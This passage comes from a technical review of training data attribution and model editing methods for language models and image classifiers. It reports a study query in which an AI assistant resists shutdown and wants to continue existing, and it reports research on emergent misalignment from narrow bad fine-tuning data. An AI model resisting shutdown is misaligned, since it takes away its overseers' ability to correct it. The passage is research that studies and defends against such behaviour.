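| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

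Gradient similarity, the weakest method overall, still found more than twice as many relevant sentences as TrackStar on the "which" questions. The "anymore" row is the least certain because only 33 questions passed the third step.

Filtering had less consistent effects on smaller models. At 68 million tokens, accuracy on "himself" and similar words rose from 58.1% to 61.7% when the relevant sentences were filtered out. The influence methods found a larger share of the relevant sentences for these words when applied to the smaller models than to the largest one.

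BM25 was perfect on "himself" and "herself". This case was easy because the two sentences differ in a single word and the filter had selected sentences by searching for such words. BM25 did about as well as K-FAC on the "which" questions and worse on the other two constructions.

Some of the apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the filter. In a hand check, the "which" filter caught only 62% of the true examples, and only 62% of the sentences it caught were true examples. If a method found one of the examples the filter missed, that would be counted as a mistake.

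Most of K-FAC's other top results were still related to the construction. For example, a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to say "the boy hurt himself". Even the hits mostly matched the test sentence closely in wording. For the largest model, 96.3% of the hits for "himself" and similar words contained the same word as the test sentence, as did 79.0% of the hits for "anymore" and related words. The method rarely connected different words that follow the same rule, although earlier work by Grosse and colleagues suggests that influence becomes more abstract in larger models.

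### Facts without their source sentences

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used a benchmark of 7,731 relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The model had to rank the right answer first in three different wordings. They tested the 5.6-billion-token model and another trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They kept only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences. This left 601 facts for the first model and 3,221 for the second.

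They then deleted every sentence that mentioned both entities of a fact the model had answered correctly. They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one of them, unless that entity was very common.

| Training corpus | Right with the full corpus | Still right after filtering | Right only after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed text | 113 | 61 | 30 |
| Wikipedia | 659 | 398 | 158 |

More than half of the correct answers stayed correct after the sentences that supported them were deleted. The filter may have missed some mentions, but models can also answer from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Christoph and colleagues (2025) in which models recalled facts even though the researchers had never found the entities involved together in the training data.

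Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains in the last column to interference. For example, once Warsaw is removed from the data, the model may correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained each model only once, and the order of the data differed between models, so chance may explain some of the gains. If so, chance also explains some of the 52 and 261 lost answers, which the study uses as its test questions.

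In the mixed corpus, at most 35% of the top ten sentences for those questions mentioned both entities, and in Wikipedia at most 26% did. BM25 did worse than TrackStar, mainly because of the subtraction. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" cancels "Paris" and leaves BM25 matching on "France". BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues used only the correct sentence.

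With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These probably rank high because the method divides each gradient by its length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. Other sentences expressed the right relation, such as "capital of", with the wrong entity or none.

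A top-ranked sentence about only one entity could be a real cause of the answer, since it might teach the model that the entity is a likely answer in general. The method could also have ranked it highly by mistake. To tell which, the study would have needed to remove the top-ranked sentences themselves and retrain, but it removed whole categories chosen in advance.

### Invented articles and misleading copies

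Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a retrieval test that makes word matching less useful. Their benchmark, FakeWiki, has 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist. Language models wrote the articles, and a filter removed titles that seemed to refer to something real. Each article comes with three kinds of variant:

- paraphrases, which keep the facts and change the wording;
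- articles written from the test answers, which put the same facts in a different context;
- anti-documents, which keep the topic, the name and much of the wording but delete or change the facts that the questions ask about.

Nine open models were trained further on this text and then asked short questions they had not seen. The questions came in one plain form and four disguised forms. A search method succeeded if its top ten results included the original article or a variant with the right facts. The table shows the methods' success rates in percent, averaged over the nine models.

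| Form of the question | Best of 11 text searches | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Wrapped in a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |

SteerFuse combines text similarity with a comparison between the document's activations and the words of the answer. About 96% of the gain from combining them came from text similarity, so the model's internals added little, except when the question's words had been replaced. ScoringModel is a small network trained on answers whose sources are known, with anti-documents among its wrong examples. It was tested on articles held out from that training, but it needs answers with known sources for part of the corpus, which ordinary pretraining data doesn't have.

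FakeWiki gives strong evidence about whether a method finds supporting text, but much weaker evidence about whether it finds influential text. The models trained on the variants as well as the originals, so any of several documents could have taught them a fact, and the benchmark counts them all as correct. An anti-document always counts as wrong, even though it may have helped the model learn the name or topic. The comparison also does not include influence functions. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank does not definitively show what caused an answer.

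*DATE-LM* (2025) instead compares attribution methods on practical tasks: selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. It includes measures to limit the advantage methods can get from word overlap. No method was best on every task, and simple baselines that don't attempt attribution were sometimes good enough. The results also depended on how the evaluation was designed.

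### Negative results for fine-tuned models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests. They give three reasons: the inverse Hessian has to be approximated very roughly for models this large, fine-tuning may not reach a minimum, and a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

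Later removal tests had mixed results. On Gemma-2B, older attribution methods failed but MAGIC succeeded, which shows that the effects of removing data were predictable. EK-FAC did moderately well in Liu and colleagues' tests on three other models. Influence functions can therefore provide useful information about fine-tuning, but how much depends heavily on the model and the test.

Influence functions already give no weight to parameter changes that don't affect the query's loss, so the third objection is stronger when the loss is a poor measure of the behaviour in question. For example, a model can become slightly less likely to give one exact refusal and still refuse every time with different wording. Choosing a better output to measure might help with this, but better approximations of the Hessian wouldn't.

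### What finding and removing can each establish

A retrieval test can show that a method finds text with a known property. A failed test is harder to interpret, because the method may have found other text that influenced the model more. The test is most informative when the text states a fact that is new to the model, the wording varies, and the candidates include near-copies that omit the fact.

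A removal test can show that a set of documents affected the output under a particular training recipe, but not why they mattered or whether any of them states the answer. It can also miss a document's effect if duplicates remain in the training data. If the test compares only one pair of training runs, a chance difference between them can look like an effect.

To combine the two, researchers can remove each method's top results, an equal number of BM25 results, or an equal number of random documents, and retrain the model several times in each case. If removing the BM25 results does as much damage, the attribution method has added nothing over text search for that purpose. The supporting text may be enough for someone who wants to check a claim or find its author, but someone who wants the model to stop making the claim needs to know what happens after the text is removed. In Sindlinger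 and colleagues' study, most of the facts remained after removal.

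## Explaining behaviour by the data that built a component

Two large studies from before 2025 used influence functions to find out what kinds of text a model learns from, besides text that states the answer directly.

### From matching words to matching themes

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compare models with 810 million and 52 billion parameters. One of their queries was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For the smaller model, the 20 most influential training sequences all shared short runs of words with the reply but had little else in common. One was a news report on Israeli politics that contained "continue existing". For the larger model, the top two sequences shared a theme with the reply but few of its words. The first was a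 science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the second was about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

The same shift towards abstract similarity appeared in programming, mathematics and text in other languages. But word order still mattered a great deal. A training sequence had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. By this measure, "Paris is the capital of France" would do little to teach a model to complete "The capital of France is".

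Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was imitating its training text rather than carrying out a sophisticated plan. The examples are consistent with this conclusion, but an influence score shows which text made the reply more likely, not how the network computes it. They also searched only a fraction of the training data and scored only the MLP weights. A fine-tuned assistant wrote the reply, but they traced it through the pretrained model, so they couldn't see what fine-tuning contributed.

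### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether models reason by retrieving answers they have seen. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 that required simple mathematics, such as calculating the slope of a line. Ranking a whole pretraining corpus for one question takes about as much computation as pretraining, so the researchers ranked a sample of 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens.

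They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. The table shows how often they found them.

| Model | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For the reasoning questions, the top documents often showed how to do the calculation. The top 100 documents included formulas or code for finding a slope for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times as common near the top as in the sample overall.

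A document's influence on one reasoning question also tended to predict its influence on others of the same type. Ruis and colleagues report *p*-values below 4 × 10⁻⁸ for these correlations, but with 5 million documents, a correlation of only 0.0025 would give a value that small. The control questions are more convincing evidence, because they looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning, and their scores mostly didn't correlate.

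The missing answers are weaker evidence than they appear in the table, because many may not have been in the sample. A keyword search of a random part of the sample found the full answer to only 1 of the 20 arithmetic questions. It did find answers to individual steps for 13 of the questions, in documents that had not ranked in the top 500. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might also rely on rare documents the sample missed, but they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

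In the larger model, however, the top-ranked documents held a bigger share of the total positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, although this may be noise. Ruis and colleagues found that deleting influential documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data lowered its accuracy more than deleting random ones. But that doesn't show that the models would lose the ability to calculate slopes without the pretraining documents about slopes.

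*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) groups documents before drawing conclusions, because document-level scores were too noisy to show which parts of the training data supported which abilities. It adds up TrackStar scores for OLMo3-7B within each of 576 combinations of topic and format. Social reasoning and scientific reasoning drew on different parts of the data. Making the model unlearn high-scoring topics, such as literature for social reasoning, hurt performance on the matching benchmark more than the random baselines did. Two models trained on other collections showed similarly selective damage, but the important topics differed.

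### Attributing a component's behaviour

All these studies trace the probability of an answer. But the influence formula works for any quantity *f* that has a gradient with respect to the parameters:

score of *z* = −(1/*n*) ∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

A positive score means that training on *z* raises *f*. If *f* is the strength of an attention pattern or a feature, the score measures how a training example affects that part of the network. Researchers can therefore find the component that matters for a prediction and then look for the training text that produced it.

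Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, go one step further and count only changes to the component's own weights, written *s*:

score of *z* = −∇ₛ*f*ᵀ *H*ₛ⁻¹ ∇ₛ*L*(*z*).

They estimate *H*ₛ, the curvature for those weights alone, with EK-FAC. Leaving out the constant 1/*n* doesn't affect the ranking.

Restricting the score to a head's own weights can change its sign. Suppose the head and an earlier layer have one weight each, and *H* is the identity matrix. If ∇*f* = (2, 1) and the training example's gradient is (−3, 10), with the head's weight listed first, the full score is −(−6 + 10) = −4, but the restricted score is 6. The example strengthens the behaviour through the head's weight but weakens it more through the earlier layer's. For an induction head, the restricted score misses text that helps by building the previous-token heads that the induction head relies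 on.

### Where induction heads come from

When a token appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and predicts it will come next. After "A B … A", it predicts "B". Chen and colleagues traced such heads in Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters.

1. Find the induction heads, using a score for how strongly each head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence.
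2. Choose a function *f* that measures how well the head does this on a set of test sequences, and compute its gradient with respect to the head's weights.
3. Score every training sample from the stretch of training in which the heads emerge.
4. Repeat that stretch with the same settings and data order, but ignore the gradients of the top-scoring samples or insert extra copies of them. The chosen samples make up at most 10% of the total.

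Removing the top samples delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads appear sooner. Removing random samples had a negligible effect, and repeating random samples didn't make the heads appear sooner in the same way. The results were similar for previous-token heads. Here the influence scores identified text that affected when part of a circuit formed, although Grosse and colleagues had expected influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits.

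The specific text mostly didn't determine whether the induction heads formed. In most cases, the heads ended up about equally strong with or without the most influential samples. They kept developing even when the researchers ignored the gradients of a random 95% of the samples. Influential samples were also spread evenly over time, and samples from earlier or later in training worked as substitutes. Chen and colleagues conclude that induction heads form gradually from many kinds of text, and that some text speeds up the process.

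That text was highly repetitive and included XML files, LaTeX documents, database records and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". A language model turned the patterns in 2,000 top samples into programs that generate similar text. The table shows how strong the induction heads were at the end of the stretch of training, with and without this synthetic text.

| Model | Original data | With synthetic text |
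|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 |

All these patterns came from the smallest model's top samples. Patterns from the 160-million-parameter model's own top samples raised its score only to 0.521. Since generated repetition works so well, a simple filter for repetitive text might find much of the useful data without influence scores, but comparing the top samples with random ones doesn't test this.

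Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by comparing the model's loss around the 500th token with its loss on the first 50. In-context learning improved when induction heads formed sooner and got worse when they were suppressed, which the researchers take as causal evidence that the heads support it. But repetitive text could separately speed up the formation of induction heads and improve in-context learning, since it rewards any mechanism that uses earlier text. The researchers concede they can't rule out such confounders. A more direct test would be to ablate the heads in the model trained on extra repetition and see whether its advantage in in-context learning disappears.

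This method needs a known component to start from. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) instead learns a rule over sparse autoencoder features that describes the behaviour, and traces that rule to the training data.

### Using a concept as the query

A component can also be a direction in the network's activations. A probe, for example, is a direction *v* chosen so that the dot product *v* · *a* is high when the activation *a* represents a certain concept. In *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), this dot product replaces the loss on a test answer:

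score of *z* = −∇(*v* · *a*(*x*))ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*),

where *x* is a test input. (Kowal and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which is needed here because *L* is a loss.) Unlike *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, this method doesn't limit the calculation to one component's weights.

A concept direction is less sensitive than the loss to the exact wording of one answer. If the direction tracks the behaviour, this partly answers Li and colleagues' objection that parameters can change without changing behaviour.

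Two further simplifications avoid gradients altogether. First, ignore the curvature and assume that an update from one text moves the activations on another text in the same way. What remains is how far training on *z* would push its own activation along *v*. The projection difference estimates this push as

*v* · (*a*(training answer) − *a*(model's own answer)).

The vector filter also leaves out the model's own answer and uses only *v* · *a*(training answer). If both answers have a dot product of 5 with *v*, the projection difference is 0, because the model already writes this kind of text, but the vector filter still gives the example a score of 5.

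| Method | Time for 1,000 training examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s |
| Projection difference | 142 s |
| Vector filter | 57 s |

The vector filter is about 20 times as fast as an influence function, even without counting the time needed to estimate the curvature. Developers can use both shortcuts to screen data before any fine-tuning.

### Finding the data behind emergent misalignment

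In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematics answers with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples with each method, retrained the models either without the highest-ranked examples or on those alone, and had a language model rate the results for traits such as "evil" from 0 to 100.

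Removing the top examples substantially lowered the ratings. Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, the rating was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high after training on the selected examples. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

The shortcuts did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions, but much worse when the two were very different. On the mathematics mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. This is likely because the network doesn't represent a wrong sum as evil, even if training on it makes the network behave worse elsewhere. A method that checks only what an example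 resembles can't detect that effect.

On a real collection of assistant conversations, however, the vector filter did best overall. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the data raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the filter ranked as safest gave the same score of 67 and an "evil" rating of 0.8. The two ratings differ by only 1.5 points on a scale of 100, so the test is stronger evidence that the model needed little data than that the filter prevents serious harm.

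### Building the trace into the model

PRISM is a language model designed to make its predictions traceable. Ley and Adebayo (2025), in *PRISM*, describe its first version, and Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, develop it further. PRISM changes only the output stage of a transformer. It writes the final residual stream *r* as a mixture of learned vectors called prototypes, plus a remainder *e*:

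*r* = Σ *aᵢpᵢ* + *e*.

The weight *aᵢ* is the cosine similarity between *r* and prototype *pᵢ*, with negative values set to zero and only the largest few kept. Multiplying by the output matrix *W* then splits the logits exactly:

logits = Σ *aᵢWpᵢ* + *We*.

A prototype with a weight of 0.8 and an entry of 5 for the word "bit" adds 4 to that word's logit. During training, extra losses keep the remainder small and pull each prototype towards the activation of some real token and each token towards a prototype. After training, the developers list the pieces of training text that activate each prototype most strongly.

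The table compares PRISM with ordinary transformers after training on 10 billion tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks, in percent.

| Parameters and training text | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb-Edu | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.23 | 42.91 |
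| 350 million, FineWeb-Edu | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.20 | 44.88 |
| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.35 | 45.22 |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.89 | 48.95 |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.67 | 47.32 |

Ley and colleagues say that PRISM lowers accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Making up that difference can take much more training. On the Nemotron text, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to reach the accuracy that the ordinary model had after 10 billion. Adding prototypes to a finished model is a poor substitute for training with them from the start, because the added prototypes stay much further from real training text.

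The split into prototypes is exact, but a prototype is linked to training text only by resemblance, so the text nearest to it isn't necessarily what taught the earlier layers to produce *r*. Ley and Adebayo nevertheless present a list of nearest texts, weighted by *aᵢ*, as an attribution that needs only one forward pass.

Ley and colleagues add an influence function that covers only the prototypes. On a model with 124 million parameters, it ran 470 times as fast as EK-FAC once they had stored a short record for every training token, and about twice as fast without those records. Its rankings overlapped substantially with those of EK-FAC, which they treat as a reference rather than as ground truth. In a separate experiment, suppressing 86 prototypes associated with sexual content lowered the average rating for such content from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2, with no loss of text quality.

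Neither experiment removes the traced text and retrains the model, so neither tests whether that text caused the predictions. The suppression confirms that the prototypes affect the output, and the overlap shows that two estimates partly agree. A retrained model would learn different prototypes, so a removal test would have to compare its predictions with the original model's instead of looking for the same prototype in both.

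## Editing a model with attribution scores

Suppressing PRISM's prototypes for sexual content was a simple case of model editing, which means altering a trained model so that one behaviour changes and everything else stays as it was. Shah and colleagues judge an edit on two sets of examples. Outputs should change on the target examples and stay the same on the reference examples. If *f* is the output before the edit and *f′* the output after it, a successful edit satisfies

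average |*f′* − *f*| ≥ *δ* on the target examples and ≤ *ε* on the reference examples,

with a large *δ* and a small *ε*.

A small average change can hide a large change on a few images. If an edit changes the margin by 5 on one reference image in 100 and leaves the others alone, the average change is only 0.05, but that image may now get the wrong label.

### Ablating the components that stand out

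COAR-EDIT (2024) uses COAR scores to decide which components to ablate.

1. Compute the scores of all components for every target and reference example.
2. For each component, compare its scores on the two sets with a *t*-statistic,

 *τ* = (*μ_T* − *μ_R*) / √(*σ_T*²/*n_T* + *σ_R*²/*n_R*),

 where *μ* and *σ*² are the mean and variance of the component's scores on the target set *T* or the reference set *R*, and *n* is the number of examples.
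3. To raise the target outputs, ablate the *k* components with the most negative *τ*. To lower them, ablate those with the most positive *τ*.

A small, consistent effect can give a more extreme *τ* than a larger, more variable one. For example, two components might both have attribution scores that average zero on the reference examples, with 20 examples in each set. If the first component's scores average −0.2 on the target examples, with a variance of 0.01 in both sets, its *τ* is −6.3. If the second's average −0.5, with a variance of 1 in both sets, its *τ* is −1.6. COAR-EDIT would ablate the first component before the second.

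The method can also select a component that doesn't help with the edit. For example, a component that averages 0 on the target examples and +1 on the reference examples gets a negative *τ*, but ablating it would only harm the reference outputs. Testing the edit on held-out examples would reveal this problem.

The table shows what Shah and colleagues achieved on image classifiers.

| Aim | Components ablated | Target accuracy before | After | Side effect |
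|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | 66% | 20% | Overall accuracy about the same |
| Help the worst group in Waterbirds | 210 of 22,720 | 64% | 83% | Average accuracy no lower |
| Help the worst group in CelebA | 26 of 22,720 | 47% | 85% | Test accuracy down 5% |
| Ignore a planted trigger | 25 of 2,306 | 37% | 84% | At most 1% on clean images |
| Ignore misleading text in a picture | 300 (0.4%) | 51% | 89% | None on pictures without text |

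Waterbirds and CelebA are standard tests of whether a classifier relies on misleading cues, such as the background behind a bird. Shah and colleagues planted the trigger by adding a blue square to half of the airplanes in the CIFAR-10 training set, so the network learned to associate the square with airplanes. Ten pairs of images, with and without the square, were enough to find the 25 filters. The edit against misleading text used 15 pairs with artificial text, but it also raised accuracy on photographs of real text from 54% to 86%.

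They also corrected individual errors. Ablating three filters made the ImageNet ResNet-50 recognise a ballpoint pen that it had misclassified as a keyboard. They edited the original model separately for each misclassified validation image, and the median loss of overall accuracy was at most 0.2%. In the pen example, the side effects were largest on other images of pen-like objects, which make up a tiny part of ImageNet. The 0.2% figure also doesn't measure the effect of applying many edits together.

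Shah and colleagues caution that ablation is probably not the most effective way to edit a model. They wanted to test whether COAR scores are useful and whether large models can be edited without gradients. They suggest combining the scores with fine-tuning for more precise changes.

### Rewriting one subcomponent by hand

Parameter decomposition allows a finer edit than ablation, because a researcher can change what a piece of a weight matrix writes without changing the condition that activates it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this in April 2026 on the 67-million-parameter language model they had decomposed with VPD. The model predicts how to complete emoticons such as ":)", and they wanted it to turn them all into surprised faces, ":o". Raising the probability of "o" after every colon would harm the model's predictions on ordinary text, so the edit had to depend on context.

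Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that are active on the first character of an emoticon and have little or no activity elsewhere. They edited one of them, keeping the direction it reads and replacing the direction it writes with the output direction of the token "o", scaled by *α*. The subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons, so they also reversed the sign of the new direction. With *α* = 3 and a reading of −2, the edited subcomponent adds −3 × −2 = 6 units in the direction of "o".

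The probability of "o" rose as intended. The edit's side effects were measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions in two places: on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon, and on tokens across the whole dataset where the subcomponent isn't important. For comparison, LoRA adapters were trained on the same weight matrix to predict "o" while keeping the surrounding predictions unchanged. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit on both measures. One trained on 10 examples did better than the hand edit near the emoticons but worse across the dataset.

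Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, since they chose a task for which the model uses a few subcomponents that it uses for almost nothing else. Their measure of success was also generous. They averaged the probability of "o" over tokens where the edited subcomponent is active, but five others also respond to emoticons, so the average doesn't show that the model now turns every emoticon into a surprised face. On the other hand, the adapters learned from examples selected using the subcomponent. A hand edit may be more useful where nobody has such examples, or where the developer needs to know exactly what changed.

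### Where a fact is and where to edit it

ROME, a method from Meng and colleagues, aims to edit a fact where the model stores it, by making a rank-one change to one MLP matrix. They chose the layer from the average results of causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject and then restores clean activations. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the tracing results for an individual fact show where to edit it.

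They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, such as the Autonomous University of Madrid being in Spain.

1. Trace the fact. For each layer, record the largest share of the lost probability that comes back when the clean activations around that layer return.
2. Use ROME at one layer to insert a false answer, such as Sweden.
3. Score the edit as (*p′* − *p*) / (1 − *p*), where *p* and *p′* are the probabilities of the false answer before and after. A rise from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.95.
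4. Repeat for nine layers, starting from the original model each time, and compare the edit scores with the tracing results.

The correlation between tracing results and edit scores was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit scores, the tracing result alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

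This result may be partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the last layer's lower scores. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and with other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving over 40% unexplained, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most clearly in a task designed to resemble it, where the edited model has to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

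Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. This is plausible because each layer adds to the residual stream, so the final logits are sums of the layers' contributions. Suppose several middle layers together add 5 to the logit of "Spain". An edit at layer 6 that ends up adding 9 to the logit of "Sweden" outweighs their contribution without changing any of those layers. The best layer to edit may therefore differ from the layers where tracing finds the original answer.

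Shah and colleagues present COAR-EDIT as evidence that localisation does help editing. This is compatible with the finding that causal tracing does not predict how well ROME edits work. COAR scores estimate the effect of ablating components, which is the edit COAR-EDIT makes. Causal tracing restores activations, whereas ROME rewrites weights, and there is no general reason to expect the effect of one to predict the effect of the other.

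Better localisation might also reduce side effects without making edits more successful. In *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), the FiNE method locates facts in individual neurons. On a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, its edit success rate was 99.3%, compared with 98.7% for ROME. On two measures of how well edits preserve other knowledge, FiNE scored 94.9 and 76.2, while ROME scored 48.0 and 46.5, although FiNE's text was less fluent. The two methods also differ in how they change the weights they choose, so these figures can't show that finding the right neurons caused the improvement.

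Another result supports Hase and colleagues' view. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) reports that locating only 200 facts, about a quarter of a dataset, and using those locations for all the edits gave better overall results than locating every fact. The paper attributes this to models storing similar facts in similar places. If so, editing needs only a rough idea of where facts of one kind are stored, and locating each fact separately adds little.

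### Editing along a circuit

These tests mostly measure whether the model repeats the new fact. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) test whether it also uses the fact. Suppose an edit changes the model's answer about the citizenship of Fernando Santos, a Portuguese football coach, to Argentina. The model should then also change its answer when asked who his country's head of state is. Models edited with ROME often repeat the new fact but fail on such questions, which combine it with another fact.

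Zhao and colleagues found a possible reason in GPT-2 Large. When a question combines two facts, additional components become active in the middle and late layers, which ROME doesn't edit. Their method, MCircKE, searches for the whole circuit before editing the model.

1. Write a prompt that chains the original facts, and a corrupted version with another subject, such as Lionel Messi.
2. Score every edge with EAP-IG and keep those with the largest absolute scores, 4,000 of them in GPT-2 Large.
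3. Train LoRA adapters on the new fact, but only for weight matrices that belong to the circuit.

The table shows accuracy in percent on chained questions and on direct questions about the edited fact. CaKE fine-tunes the model on additional chained questions that it generates from the new fact.

| Method | GPT-2 Large, chained | Direct | GPT-2 XL, chained | Direct | GPT-J, chained | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
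| LoRA without a circuit | 24.1 | 48.9 | 25.6 | 52.9 | 9.8 | 47.6 |
| ROME | 15.0 | 53.0 | 12.5 | 61.5 | 23.2 | 52.5 |
| CaKE | 35.0 | 71.7 | 40.5 | 76.7 | 56.3 | 85.3 |
| MCircKE | 50.4 | 64.9 | 49.0 | 73.9 | 59.3 | 85.2 |

MCircKE did best on chained questions in all three models, but its lead over CaKE shrank from 15 points on GPT-2 Large to 3 on GPT-J, the largest model. Its edits changed scores on two general benchmarks by at most a quarter of a percentage point. These small changes suggest that the edits preserve general ability, but the benchmarks give little information about closely related facts, where side effects are most likely.

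It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from finding the right circuit. The prompt in the first step already joins the facts in the chain, and ROME doesn't receive that information. The circuit also may not restrict the edit much. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers with a few weight matrices each, and one edge is enough to include a matrix, so 4,000 edges could leave most of the model open to change. The fairest control is to edit an equally large set of randomly chosen matrices.

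### Unlearning by matching a datamodel

Removing knowledge raises the same doubts about location. Some unlearning methods change only selected parameters, but Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, consider their effectiveness uncertain because rigorous tests are lacking. A different approach uses training data attribution scores to determine what the edited model should output, without specifying which weights to change.

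*Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg et al., 2024) defines unlearning as successful if the model then behaves like one retrained without the chosen forget set. Many methods try to do this by raising the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the remaining data, but it is hard to know when to stop. A model that had never seen an unusual photograph might get it badly wrong, but it would still recognise an ordinary one from similar training images. The right loss therefore differs between photographs and is unknown without retraining.

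A datamodel can estimate the margin a model would have if it were trained without the forget set. Suppose the model's current margin on a photograph is 3 and the scores of the examples in the forget set add up to 2.2. The predicted margin after removal is 3 − 2.2 = 0.8. Datamodel matching has two steps.

1. Predict the outputs of a retrained model in this way, for a sample of the data that includes the forget set.
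2. Fine-tune the existing model until its outputs match the predictions.

Because each photograph has its own target, the fine-tuning doesn't keep pushing the loss up after reaching the right value.

Georgiev and colleagues also propose a stricter test of unlearning. An established test checks whether an attacker can tell forgotten examples from examples the model never saw, but a model that answers at random would pass it. For each example, their measure, KLoM, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution of the example's margin across many unlearned models and the distribution across many retrained models, so a perfect score is 0. On CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, datamodel matching came closer to retraining than existing methods that used similar amounts of computation. It worked nearly as well with predicted outputs as with the outputs of models that had actually been retrained.

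Like other additive predictions, these can be wrong if examples in the forget set interact strongly, and the model will then be fine-tuned toward the wrong outputs. KLoM would detect the error, but only if retrained models are available for comparison. Like the test for COAR-EDIT, KLoM compares only outputs, so it can't show that the information is gone from the weights.

### Deleting, repeating or rewriting the same examples

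Developers can also change the training data and fine-tune again. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) compares three ways of doing this, using the same influential examples for each. It studies abstention, the tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer, in four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

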